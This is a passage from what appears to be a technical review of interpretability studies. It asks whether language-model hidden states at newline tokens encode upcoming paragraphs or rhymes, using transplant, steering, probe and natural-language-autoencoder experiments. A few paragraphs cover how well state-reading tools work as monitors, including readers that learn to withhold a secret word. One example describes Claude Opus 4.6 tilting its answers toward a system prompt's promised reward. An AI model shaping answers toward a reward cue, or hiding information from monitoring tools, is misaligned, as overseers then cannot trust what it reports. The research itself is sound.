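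The scan therefore supports only the claim that the double newline is the first token whose state alone is enough to lead to the next paragraph, which is narrower than the team's claim. It doesn't establish whether the model forms the content there, or whether it relies on that state when the full context is available. In rhyming poems, Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the newline in many models, but only one of those models relied on it.

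### Mixing the layers of two runs

To find out which layers matter, the team built hybrid states from two runs. The prompts asked for 50 words about cleaning a house and then 50 words about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. The paper doesn't name the model for this test, but the 42 layers match Gemma 2 9B. With $h_A^l$ and $h_B^l$ for the double newline's state at layer $l$ in the two runs, a hybrid that changes over after layer $K$ is

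$$\tilde{h}^{\,l} = \begin{cases} h_A^{l} & \text{if } l \le K \\ h_B^{l} & \text{if } l > K \end{cases}$$

The team transplanted hybrids for each value of $K$ and also built the reverse hybrids, with the lower layers from run B. They measured how similarity to the two original paragraphs changed as $K$ increased. Layers 0 to 25 made little difference, with changes below 0.05. Layers 25 to 35 made the largest difference, at 0.15 to 0.25, and the last layer added about 0.1.

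The hybrid overwrites the newline's state at every layer, so a change at layer 10 can't affect layer 30 at that position. Below the last layer, a state can influence the text only when later tokens attend to it. The test therefore shows at which layers later tokens get the topic, which may not be where Gemma computes it. The early layers may have been essential in the source run, but the saved states of layers 25 to 35 would already include their results.

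The jump at the last layer comes from the first token, the only one that this layer's state directly affects. That token might be "Polycystic" in one run and "Monster" in the other, and the model then tends to stay on that subject.

The 0.15 to 0.25 change is presumably for layers 25 to 35 together, since a change that large from each layer would add up to more than the similarity to one paragraph could plausibly change. If so, the first token alone has roughly half as much effect as those layers combined.

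The hybrid test also has an advantage that the paper doesn't discuss. As $K$ moves from 25 to 35, the last layer always comes from the same run, so the first token's probabilities stay the same. Any change in the text over this range must come from later tokens attending to the newline. This answers the first-token objection more directly than the revealed-token baselines, which can only try to match the help that the first token gives. It is good evidence that the newline's middle layers carry some of the topic separately from the opening word.

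Layers 25 to 35 are about 60% to 80% of the way through the network, somewhat later than the halfway peak in GPT-J. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-J experiment transplanted one layer at a time and let the layers above recompute everything. Different models may also encode the topic at different depths.

The main weakness is that the team used only one pair of topics. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of samples, giving 100 per configuration in one paragraph and 64 per condition in the next. These may have been separate runs, but the paper doesn't say so.

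For the 64 samples, the team scored only the continuation closest to each original paragraph. They wanted to know whether the information was available at all, and the best of many attempts is a reasonable measure of that. But it can hide large differences in how often a topic comes up. If a share $p$ of continuations is about kidney disease, the chance that at least one of 64 will be is

$$1 - (1-p)^{64}$$

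With $p$ at only 5%, this is already 96%. A hybrid that rarely produces text about kidney disease could therefore score nearly as well as one that almost always does. The early layers might shift the balance between the two topics considerably without changing the best match much, so it is less certain than the figures suggest that their contribution is small. Running the test on the 20 topic pairs from the position scan and counting how many continuations were on each topic would give a much more reliable answer.

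## Swapping the newline state between rhyming poems

In the paragraph experiments, the receiving prompt contained almost nothing apart from the transplanted state. Rhyme studies instead move the newline's state from one poem into another, where the model can still attend to the original rhyme word. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line matched the transplanted rhyme in most completions. In all the other models tested this way, the second line almost always kept its own poem's rhyme or didn't rhyme at all, even where a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the newline's state.

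### Candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

These studies follow up a 2025 finding from Anthropic. Researchers there gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that breaks a model's computation into components called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before Claude had written any of the second line.

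To test whether Claude used these features, they suppressed both and added a feature for "green", at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made Claude end the line with that word in 70% of cases. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison.

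The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed some features, or Claude may not always choose a rhyme in advance. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders can't reproduce the finding because the model is proprietary and the method is complex. Swapping hidden states needs no transcoder, so it is much easier to try on open models.

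### Two poems that differ in one word

Ma and Rui ran such swaps on 14 models: six sizes of Qwen3 up to 32 billion parameters, four of Gemma-3 up to 27 billion and four of Llama-3 up to 70 billion. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear".

They saved the newline's state from the "fear" run, wrote it into the "fright" run at one layer, and sampled 20 completions. They counted how many rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They repeated this at every layer for all five pairs, and did the same with the state of the rhyme word. The two lines differ only in their last word, so any difference between the newline states must come from that word.

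The prompts printed in the appendix also include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". The next-token prediction at the newline is therefore never used to generate text, which removes the first-token hint that complicated the paragraph experiments.

In Gemma-3-27B, the transplanted rhyme appeared most often when the state was swapped at layer 33 of 62, in 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui calculated the interval by resampling the pairs, since completions of the same poem aren't independent, but with only five pairs it may still be too narrow. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Choosing the best of 62 layers also biases the 63% upward, though probably not by much, because replacing the newline's state at all layers gave 67%.

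The all-layer swaps show how unusual this model is:

| Model | New rhyme after replacing the rhyme word's state | New rhyme after replacing the newline's state |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Three of the smaller Qwen3 models reached 7% at the newline. That is probably noise, because one of them, the 0.6B model, reached only 1% at the rhyme word.

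Probes gave a very different impression from the swaps. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line, and tested them on another 200. In Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and every size of Gemma-3, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first token of the second line. The contrast is most striking in Gemma-3-12B, where the newline passed this test but replacing its state never changed the rhyme. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may record the rhyme word simply by attending to it, whether or not any later token uses that information.

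Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a similar swap on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. The two four-line poems in each pair were identical up to the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced the newline's state at every layer with the one from the other poem and let the model write the whole fourth line. Of 1,260 lines, 11 took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. That difference could easily be due to chance.

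Gemma 2 2B doesn't rhyme very reliably. Without a transplant, 357 of the 1,260 lines (28%) rhymed with the third line, so even a perfect transplant would probably have given the new rhyme in only about 28% of lines. But Jacopin calculates that the test could detect a rate as low as 1.4%, so the null result is still informative.

The swap did make more lines begin with the other poem's third-line rhyme word, 33 compared with 4 at baseline. The prompt stopped at the newline, so the all-layer swap also replaced the newline's next-token prediction. The newline states of the two poems also differed, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925. The newline state contained some information about the last word, but this had little or no effect on the rhyme.

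### How the rhyme reaches the newline

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the rhyme word's state was very effective in the early layers and much less so from around layer 30. Replacing the newline's state became effective at about the same layer. The earlier experiment with capital cities had a similar transition.

This is probably because information about the rhyme is added to the newline's state at around this depth. If a researcher replaces that state at layer 20, the new state contains little about "fear" yet, and the layers above then add information about "fright" from the word itself. By layer 33, the newline's state already contains the rhyme, so replacing the state replaces the rhyme too. Changing the earlier word at that point is too late to affect the rhyme information already in the newline's state.

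Ma and Rui traced this step to a few attention heads. Each attention layer has many heads, which draw on earlier tokens in different ways. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the newline attended to the rhyme word. In each of the top three, at least 95% of the newline's attention went to the rhyme word.

Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions. Presumably the heads do much the same job, so the original rhyme persists unless nearly all of them are replaced.

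A stricter version tested the whole route from the rhyme word to the newline. Ma and Rui first replaced only the rhyme word's state and recorded what the five heads then wrote at the newline. They inserted those outputs into a second, otherwise unaltered run. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, which is 90% of the best full swap's rate. The 90% is a rough estimate because there were only five pairs of poems, and its interval extends past 100%. The comparisons are clearer, since neither randomly chosen heads nor the layers' MLPs ever produced the new rhyme.

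Qwen3 seems to find the rhyme differently. Hanna and Ameisen traced the features behind rhymes in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and found that the models begin the second line with little preparation. As the line nears its end, features that signal this make the model attend to the end of the first line, and it retrieves the rhyme sound only then. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features near the start of the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early.

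A model that works like this doesn't need the newline to carry the rhyme, because it can go back to the rhyme word when it has to produce a rhyme. This would explain the null result in Qwen3-32B, although Hanna and Ameisen traced features only in the smaller models.

### A rhyme sound or a chosen word

The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented particular words, whereas a swap counts as successful if the second line ends in any word with the right sound. A newline state that records only "the last line ended in 'fear'" would be enough to produce "appear", even if the model had not yet considered any word for the end of the second line. The 63% for Gemma-3-27B is therefore weaker evidence about future text than the Claude finding, because information about the coming rhyme is also information about a word already in the poem.

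Maar and colleagues tried to separate the two by steering between "night" and "light", which rhyme, so a record of the rhyme sound can't favour either word. They collected first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, and used the average difference between the two groups' newline states to push the model from one word towards the other. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

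This suggests that the newline can influence the choice of word as well as the sound, at least in the larger model, but the figures come from a single test poem and a handful of first lines. Lines that suggest "night" are also likely to be about darkness, so the steering may have changed the poem's subject, and its last word only as a result.

### Size, family and method

Within Gemma-3, size seems to matter, since the newline had no effect at 12 billion parameters and a large one at 27 billion. But Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger still and showed almost no effect. Results from Maar and colleagues also suggest an effect in a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, so size can't be the whole explanation.

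Maar and colleagues studied 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with steering vectors. To steer from rhymes with "sick" towards rhymes with "pain", they averaged the newline's state at layer $l$ over 85 first lines of each kind and took the difference:

$$s^{l} = 1.5\,\big(\bar{h}^{\,l}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}^{\,l}_{\text{sick}}\big)$$

They then added $s^l$ to the newline's state in a new poem. Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, with and without instruction tuning.

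They also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It tends to be active at the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but not at the newline after the second line, which completes the couplet. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not noticeably active at the newline, which is consistent with newline steering failing in Llama.

The model family therefore seems to matter. One possible reason is that Gemma splits a comma and the newline after it into two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them. A separate newline token may be a convenient place to store information about the rhyme. But having that token can't be enough, because the smaller Gemma-3 models split the text in the same way. Ma and Rui leave open what in the architecture or training of Gemma-3-27B makes the difference.

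The size of the effect depends on the method. A swap inserts a state from one real run, whereas steering adds an exaggerated average difference to the existing state. When Ma and Rui steered Gemma-3-27B at the newline, 85–95% of completions took the new rhyme across layers 30 to 40, compared with 63% for the swap. A swap might therefore work less well in Gemma 2 9B than the steering result suggests, but neither team tried one on that model. The method probably doesn't explain the null results in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because steering at the newline failed there too.

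An apparent conflict over the smallest models has largely disappeared. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported in April that the Claude finding replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but Jacopin corrected this in September. Steering had worked at only one position, as in Claude, but that position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word. An intervention there can change the next word directly, so it doesn't show that the model had chosen a rhyme before starting the line.

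Jacopin then steered at the newline by adding features for particular words, and let Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B write the whole line. The models usually wrote the added word immediately. In one set-up with Gemma 2 2B, it was the first word of 703 out of 720 lines. A typical line, "Around the town, she went about", begins with the added word but keeps the poem's own rhyme. The number of lines with the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but all 38 contained the added word somewhere. At baseline, 17 lines had reached the same rhyme without it.

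These steering tests might have missed a plan, because Jacopin searched for features that directly promote a word, and a planned rhyme may be represented differently. The swap in Gemma 2 2B is better evidence because it replaces the whole state and doesn't depend on finding the right features. Jacopin regards the results as a sign that the Claude finding may not extend to small models, not as a refutation of it. That seems right, since none of the models had more than 2.6 billion parameters.

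### When the original rhyme word stays visible

After a swap, the poem still contains "fright", but the newline's state comes from a poem about "fear", and the tokens of the second line can attend to both. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that accounted for 59–93% of the steering effect in four examples. Both heads attend to the rhyme word as well as the newline. The team suggests that steering at the newline worked slightly less well than steering at the rhyme word because the heads still received information from the unaltered rhyme word.

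The 63% in Gemma-3-27B therefore measures how often the newline's state overrides a visible word that points to a different rhyme. The rate could well be higher if that word were hidden. A neutral prompt has no competing cue, so even a weak trace of a topic or rhyme in the transplanted state may be enough to determine the text.

Ma and Rui ask whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the newline, or whether the newline matters only when someone alters it. Maar and colleagues have some evidence from Gemma 3 27B, where they blocked attention to the rhyme word, the newline or both. The model rhymed poorly with both blocked, but well with either one available. (Presumably the newline could still attend to the rhyme word, or it would have had no rhyme to pass on.) The newline is therefore sufficient for rhyming but not necessary. The model led up to the rhyme best with neither blocked,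 which suggests that it normally uses both.

In the models where the swap failed, the newline's state doesn't override the rhyme word. The state may still carry information about the rhyme, and the probes suggest that it does in several models. To test whether the model can use this information, one could combine the two methods by swapping the newline's state in Qwen3-32B and then hiding the original rhyme word from the second line. If the new rhyme appeared, the newline's state must have contained it in a usable form. If the model stopped rhyming, the information that the probe reads is probably of little use to the model's own layers.

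Hanna and Ameisen found the same ambiguity with stories. Their prompts gave the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, probes on the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well. They then replaced that token's state at every layer with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other story's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the time the animal didn't change.

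They conclude that the information found by the probes has little causal effect on the choice of animal. This is a fair conclusion about the model's behaviour with the full prompt, but the state may still have held the other animal. The receiving prompt still contained its own first sentence, and the model could choose an animal from that instead. Transplanting the state into a neutral prompt would better test what it contains.

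The paragraph experiments, by contrast, show that the double newline can supply the topic when nothing else in the context does, but not that Gemma relies on it when the context also includes the user's instruction. An equivalent of the poem swap would exchange the double-newline states of two texts with different second topics and leave both instructions in place. If the new paragraph's topic then matched the transplanted state and not the instruction, that would be good evidence that Gemma relies on the newline.

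## Models trained to describe a transplanted state

An unmodified model can only continue the text from a transplanted state, and a topic or rhyme that the state holds for later may never appear in the continuation. Researchers have therefore fine-tuned whole copies of a model to describe a state in words, going beyond the trained soft prompts used with GPT-J. Given Claude Opus 4.6's state at a newline in a couplet, one such model output the word that would end the next line. But the fine-tuned model is also a capable language model, so it may have inferred the word itself instead of reading it from the state.

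### Training on neighbouring text

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four models to answer questions about hidden states. The reader's prompt gives the number of the source layer, then a placeholder token (a question mark) for each state, then the question. After the reader's second layer, the team adds each source state $v_i$ to the reader's own state $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

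$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

This adds to the placeholder's own state instead of replacing it. The team had tried overwriting that state, as in an ordinary transplant, but the states at the placeholders then grew by a factor of up to 100,000 during training. Their version for Claude 3.5 Haiku does overwrite the state, at an earlier layer.

About 600,000 of the million training examples used ordinary web pages and chats. The reader received the state of one token, or of several in a row, and had to write the tokens just before or just after. The paper gives the maximum length as 20 tokens in one place and 50 in another. The target never included the tokens whose states the reader received, so copying those tokens didn't help.

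Half of the neighbouring-text task, predicting upcoming text from a state, is almost exactly the test that interests us. However, Karvonen and colleagues used the task only to prepare the reader model for other kinds of question, and they evaluated it only on those. In one comparison with the number of examples held fixed, adding the task improved most of the other scores. We can't tell from this whether the upcoming text or the preceding text helped, and the Claude version learned only to recover preceding text. The targets also came from the original documents, so if a state encoded what the model was about to write but the human author had written something else, training counted the model's version as wrong.

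Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made upcoming text the main target. They cut web passages into three segments of 16 tokens each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read the first two, and the reader used the states of the middle segment to predict the third. Each state first went through a bottleneck that kept only 16 of 32,768 learned concepts. With $\mathcal{E}(a)$ for what came through and $s_t$ for the tokens of the third segment, the loss was

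$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1,\ldots,s_{t-1},\,\mathcal{E}(a)\big)$$

The loss fell steadily during training, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the bottleneck passed on more and more useful information. That is probably part of the reason, but the reader model was also learning to continue web text, which would lower the loss even if the states contributed nothing new.

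The formula also shows that the reader has the true tokens up to $s_{t-1}$, as in the GPT-J experiment. By the end of the segment, these tokens probably matter more than the states. Ma and Rui found that linear probes on single states in general text predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from overall token frequencies. A second reader, trained on the same passages but given the middle segment's text instead of its states, would have shown what the states contributed.

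### From a state to a description and back

Training a reader to describe states is hard when nobody knows the right description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues get around this by training two copies of the model together, a pair they call a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

The first copy, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt with a special token in it. The team replaces that token's embedding with a single hidden state, rescaled by a constant, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only this description and has to rebuild the state. It consists of the model's layers up to the one the state came from, followed by a learned affine map. With $h$ for the state, $z$ for the description and $R$ for the reconstructor, the loss is

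$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average state:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

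A reconstructor that always returned the average state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never met a hidden state in place of an embedding, so the team first fine-tuned them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The team had prompted Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", for example, Opus 4.5 wrote that the name "Joseon Dynasty" had to be completed.

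The verbalizer therefore learned to make forecasts from examples written by a model that had read the text, and a penalty during reinforcement learning then kept its writing close to that style. It would have made forecasts whether or not the states contained anything about later text, so a forecast in a description is evidence of such information only if we have some other reason to think its content came from the state.

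### "Rabbit", "mouse" and the edited description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the Claude 3.5 Haiku study's couplet, which begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They gave their reader model Claude Opus 4.6's hidden state at the newline after this line. The reader model's description suggested a comic verse about a rabbit, gave possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit", and mentioned "habit". Opus 4.6 then wrote the same second line as Haiku had, about a starving rabbit.

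The description also got a lot wrong. It gave "rabbit" as the last word before the newline, although the line ended in "grab it", and it quoted sentences that were nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses one of these, a phrase about wearing a white jacket, as an example of invented detail. It advises reading the descriptions for themes rather than single claims. On that advice, we can conclude that the reader linked the newline to rabbits, but it is less clear that the description placed "rabbit" at the end of the coming line.

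To test whether the description had anything to do with what Opus 4.6 wrote, the team edited it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the two rebuilt states:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edit}}) - R(z_{\text{orig}}), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

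They scaled this difference by $\alpha$ and added it to the newline's state at one layer. A typical result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. The team estimates a success rate of roughly half. Some completions were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

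This edit steers the newline's original state, so everything the description missed is still there. A transplant would instead replace that state with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" description. The team tried this too, and it did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote. This could be because a rebuilt state lacks 20–40% of the variance, or because the rhyme depends on a different layer or on several tokens.

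The same replacement did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it consistently produced "mouse". The NLA in that test used the layer where the earlier study had located the rhyme. I think this result is better evidence than the edit on Opus 4.6, although it appears only as a sentence in an appendix. Everything in the new state had passed through a written description, and the state still led the model to the word described.

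Neither result shows that the original description was right. The edit pushed Opus 4.6 towards "mouse" and "house", which were both in the edited text. Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit did not make the model choose another of its own candidate rhymes. The team acknowledges that the edit might have promoted "mouse" in general, and offers another experiment that this can't explain. In that experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a state from the system prompt, odd answers became more common, though the edit added no request for them. The behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface.

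Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw a weaker conclusion from these edits. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if it were told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. In the couplet example, the edit would act like a hint to write about a mouse. Its success would show that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that the model responds to, but not that the newline's state already contained "rabbit".

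As a further control to help decide between the two readings, the team could build the vector from a description that never mentions rabbits, for example by changing "dog" to "mouse". If that vector removed "rabbit" from the couplet just as well, the word "rabbit" in the original description would have contributed nothing to the effect.

### Content that the reader supplies

The couplet is easy to predict, so a reader that recovered only "carrot" and "grab it" from the newline's state could well guess "rabbit" on its own. Li and colleagues examined this problem for factual questions, and their results apply to both trained and untrained readers.

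Their trained reader, LIT, receives the states of all the prompt's tokens at one layer. It averaged 64% on the six kinds of question where Patchscopes had averaged 38%, but the same model did just as well with the text alone. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the original prompt from the states, and had Llama answer from the reconstructed text. This also gave 64% with the states of all the tokens. With only one token's state, taken from layer 15, it gave about 30%, compared with about 10% for Patchscopes from that layer. A single state can therefore contain enough of the preceding text for another model to work out an answer.

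Next, they made up a set of people and fine-tuned a source model on biographies that gave each person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. The reader never saw the biographies. The source prompts named a person without stating the facts, so a reader could answer correctly only by getting the facts from the states or by guessing. In one version, the facts fitted the cultural background that the name suggested. In another, the team shuffled them between people, and in a third they used fantasy names and facts. The averages over the six attributes were:

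| Facts learned by the source model | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the accuracy disappeared once the facts could no longer be guessed from the names, even though the team had checked that the source model knew the fantasy facts. The 12% for Patchscopes comes mainly from sports and board games. Li and colleagues attribute this to luck, because there are few popular sports and games, and Patchscopes got credit if any of its many outputs contained the answer. In the shuffled version, the readers' answers also matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the source model had learned.

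The reverse test is even more worrying, because the source model was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the fantasy people, and only the reader had learned about them. Patchscopes still gave the correct answer 37% of the time and LIT 27%, compared with 35% and 24% when both models had learned the facts. Guessing would account for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a reader can evidently recognise a name in a state and supply the attributes from its own training.

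Karvonen and colleagues answered this with their own version of the shuffled test. They trained readers only on states from the original models, then applied them unchanged to copies fine-tuned on 100 made-up people. In the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without reader training to about 14% with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%, though the choice of training data made no clear difference there. The readers hadn't been trained on the shuffled facts, so at least part of what they reported must have come from the states. But they recovered only a small part of what the source models had learned, since those models answered over 80% of direct questions correctly.

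The reader model's own ability is a bigger problem when testing for upcoming text than when testing for facts. Language models are trained to predict what comes next, so a reader that recovers the gist of the preceding text can produce a good forecast from any state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their verbalizer is less able to do this than a model that reads the whole text, because it gets only one state. They call this speculation, and the success of the rebuilt prompts is evidence against it.

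### Reconstruction scores and repeated claims

The reconstruction score is the most natural reply to the objection. The reconstructor receives only the description, so a verbalizer that made everything up could not reach 0.6 to 0.8. Deleting a true claim from a description also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was noisy for individual texts.

But a description can score well even if it contains nothing about later text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description, and it explained 64% of the variance. An NLA that read the states of 12 consecutive tokens explained about 80%, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11 tokens in a row from the text. Most of the score can therefore be achieved from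 recent wording alone, and information about later text can improve it only slightly.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well the score picks out a correct description. Using the reconstructor from one released NLA, he turned different descriptions into vectors and compared how close they were to a given state. The state's own description was closer than descriptions of states from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it was closer than fluent versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. Chance is 50% and the standard error was 6.7 points, so this result could easily be luck. The false claims were about the conversation itself, which should be easier to check than claims about text the model has yet to write.

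In the couplet, whether the newline's state leads to "rabbit" or "mouse" is this kind of detail. A good reconstruction would show that the description fits a carrot poem better than a text on Korean history, but it could hardly show which animal comes next.

Another check is whether the reader repeats a claim across nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the reader describe each of the last ten tokens of various texts and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in earlier ones. They measured this only for claims about the preceding text, since those are easy to verify. Repetition can weed out random inventions like the white jacket, but not sensible guesses about the continuation. Adjacent tokens share nearly all of their preceding text, so a reader that guesses the continuation would tend to make the same guess at each of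 them.

Judging a claim by whether it recurs across tokens can also count against the most interesting findings. In the Gemma position scan, the next paragraph's topic appeared abruptly at the double newline. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, interventions changed the rhyme only at the newline. If a model prepares its next line or paragraph at a single boundary token, a correct claim about that upcoming text would appear only once and look unreliable.

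### Checking forecasts against the model's own text

Unlike most claims in these descriptions, forecasts are simple to check by letting the source model continue the text. Bazzani and Mossing used this check in the last 50 steps of training, when they showed a judge model the text, four continuations of up to 40 tokens, and the verbalizer's descriptions. The judge rewarded specific, correct claims and penalised wrong ones, including claims about what comes next.

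The share of accurate claims rose substantially, but the accuracy measure covers only claims about the preceding text, so it isn't clear whether the forecasts improved. With the reward applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague. After a sentence on a Korean language programme, the original NLA predicted that "Korean culture" or "Korean language learning" would come next, while the one trained with the reward from the start predicted "an organizational or cultural claim extension". A verbalizer could also earn a reward for correct forecasts by getting better at guessing continuations instead of reading them from the state, which would make its descriptions more accurate but less useful as evidence about the state.

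*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read hidden states help to predict how a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. For both of the main models, none of the three tools did better than a predictor that had only the transcript. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't help. The tools' output was often noisy or repeated the transcript.

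Descriptions of states sometimes lead to more accurate answers than the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few states than when it read the text. The descriptions evidently made information available that Qwen3-8B doesn't report when asked directly. But these are facts about the author, and nobody has shown the same for upcoming text.

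A description that leaves out the coming text is also weak evidence that the state doesn't carry it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then trained readers on those models' states. In the clearest case, a reader trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, but readers trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time. Probes could still find the word inside these readers, so the information had reached them and they had learned not to report it.

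### What this means for the untrained paragraph tests

When Gemma or Llama receives the state of a double newline in a blank prompt, it also has to write a fluent paragraph from whatever the state provides. For example, Llama wrote advice on sleep where the original paragraph was about migraine. The receiving model wasn't trained to forecast text from states, which removes one source of invention. It is also the same model that produced the state, so the two don't differ in knowledge as they did in the shuffled test, and that test's low scores don't apply here.

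The result with rebuilt prompts does apply here, and it strengthens the earlier concern that the state at a double newline holds little more than some information about the user's request or the current subject. If a single state can preserve part of the preceding text, the receiving model could write a suitable paragraph from that part alone.

To measure how much such a trace can explain, a researcher could put a one-sentence summary of the preceding text into the blank prompt instead of the transplanted state. If the resulting paragraphs were just as similar to the originals, the state would not need to contain more than the summary. In the story experiments by Jung and colleagues, hidden states outperformed text embeddings by only 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision (maximum 1), even for the next event.

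The paragraph tests could also use the idea behind the shuffled facts. One could fine-tune a source model to follow an arbitrary rule, such as always writing about volcanoes after a paragraph on cooking, and transplant its hidden state at the double newline into an unmodified copy. Neither the preceding text nor the copy's training would connect cooking to volcanoes, so if the copy wrote about volcanoes more often than usual, the topic must have been in the state. A failure would be weaker evidence that the topic was absent, because the fantasy facts show that a reader can miss what a fine-tuned model has learned.

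## How far ahead the evidence reaches

Researchers found that hidden states carry information about the next few tokens in GPT-J and about a whole paragraph's topic in Gemma 2. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers transplanted different amounts of each model's activations into different contexts and used different criteria for a match.

| Model and study | Source token | Layers moved | Receiving context | Target | Comparison | Result |
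|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B, Pal and colleagues | Last token of a passage | One (layer 14) | Trained prompt plus the true next token | Token after next | Pair counts: 20% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B, *Extracting Paragraphs* | Double newline | All | Start marker and double newline | Next paragraph, on a new topic | Two revealed tokens: 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Pochinkov and colleagues | Double newline | All | Start marker and double newline | Next paragraph, on a new topic | States before the newline: 0.12 | 0.48 |
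| Llama-3.2-3B, Pochinkov and colleagues | Double newline | All | Start marker and double newline | Next paragraph of varied text | Five revealed tokens: 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui | Newline after line one | One (layer 33) | Poem with another rhyme | Rhyme of line two | Gemma-3-12B: 0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Newline after line one | One | Prompt of a trained reader | Last word of line two | None | "Rabbit" named, in one couplet |

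The paragraph rows give average cosine similarities. *Extracting Paragraphs* and the Llama experiment used the same embedding model.

### Three measures with no common scale

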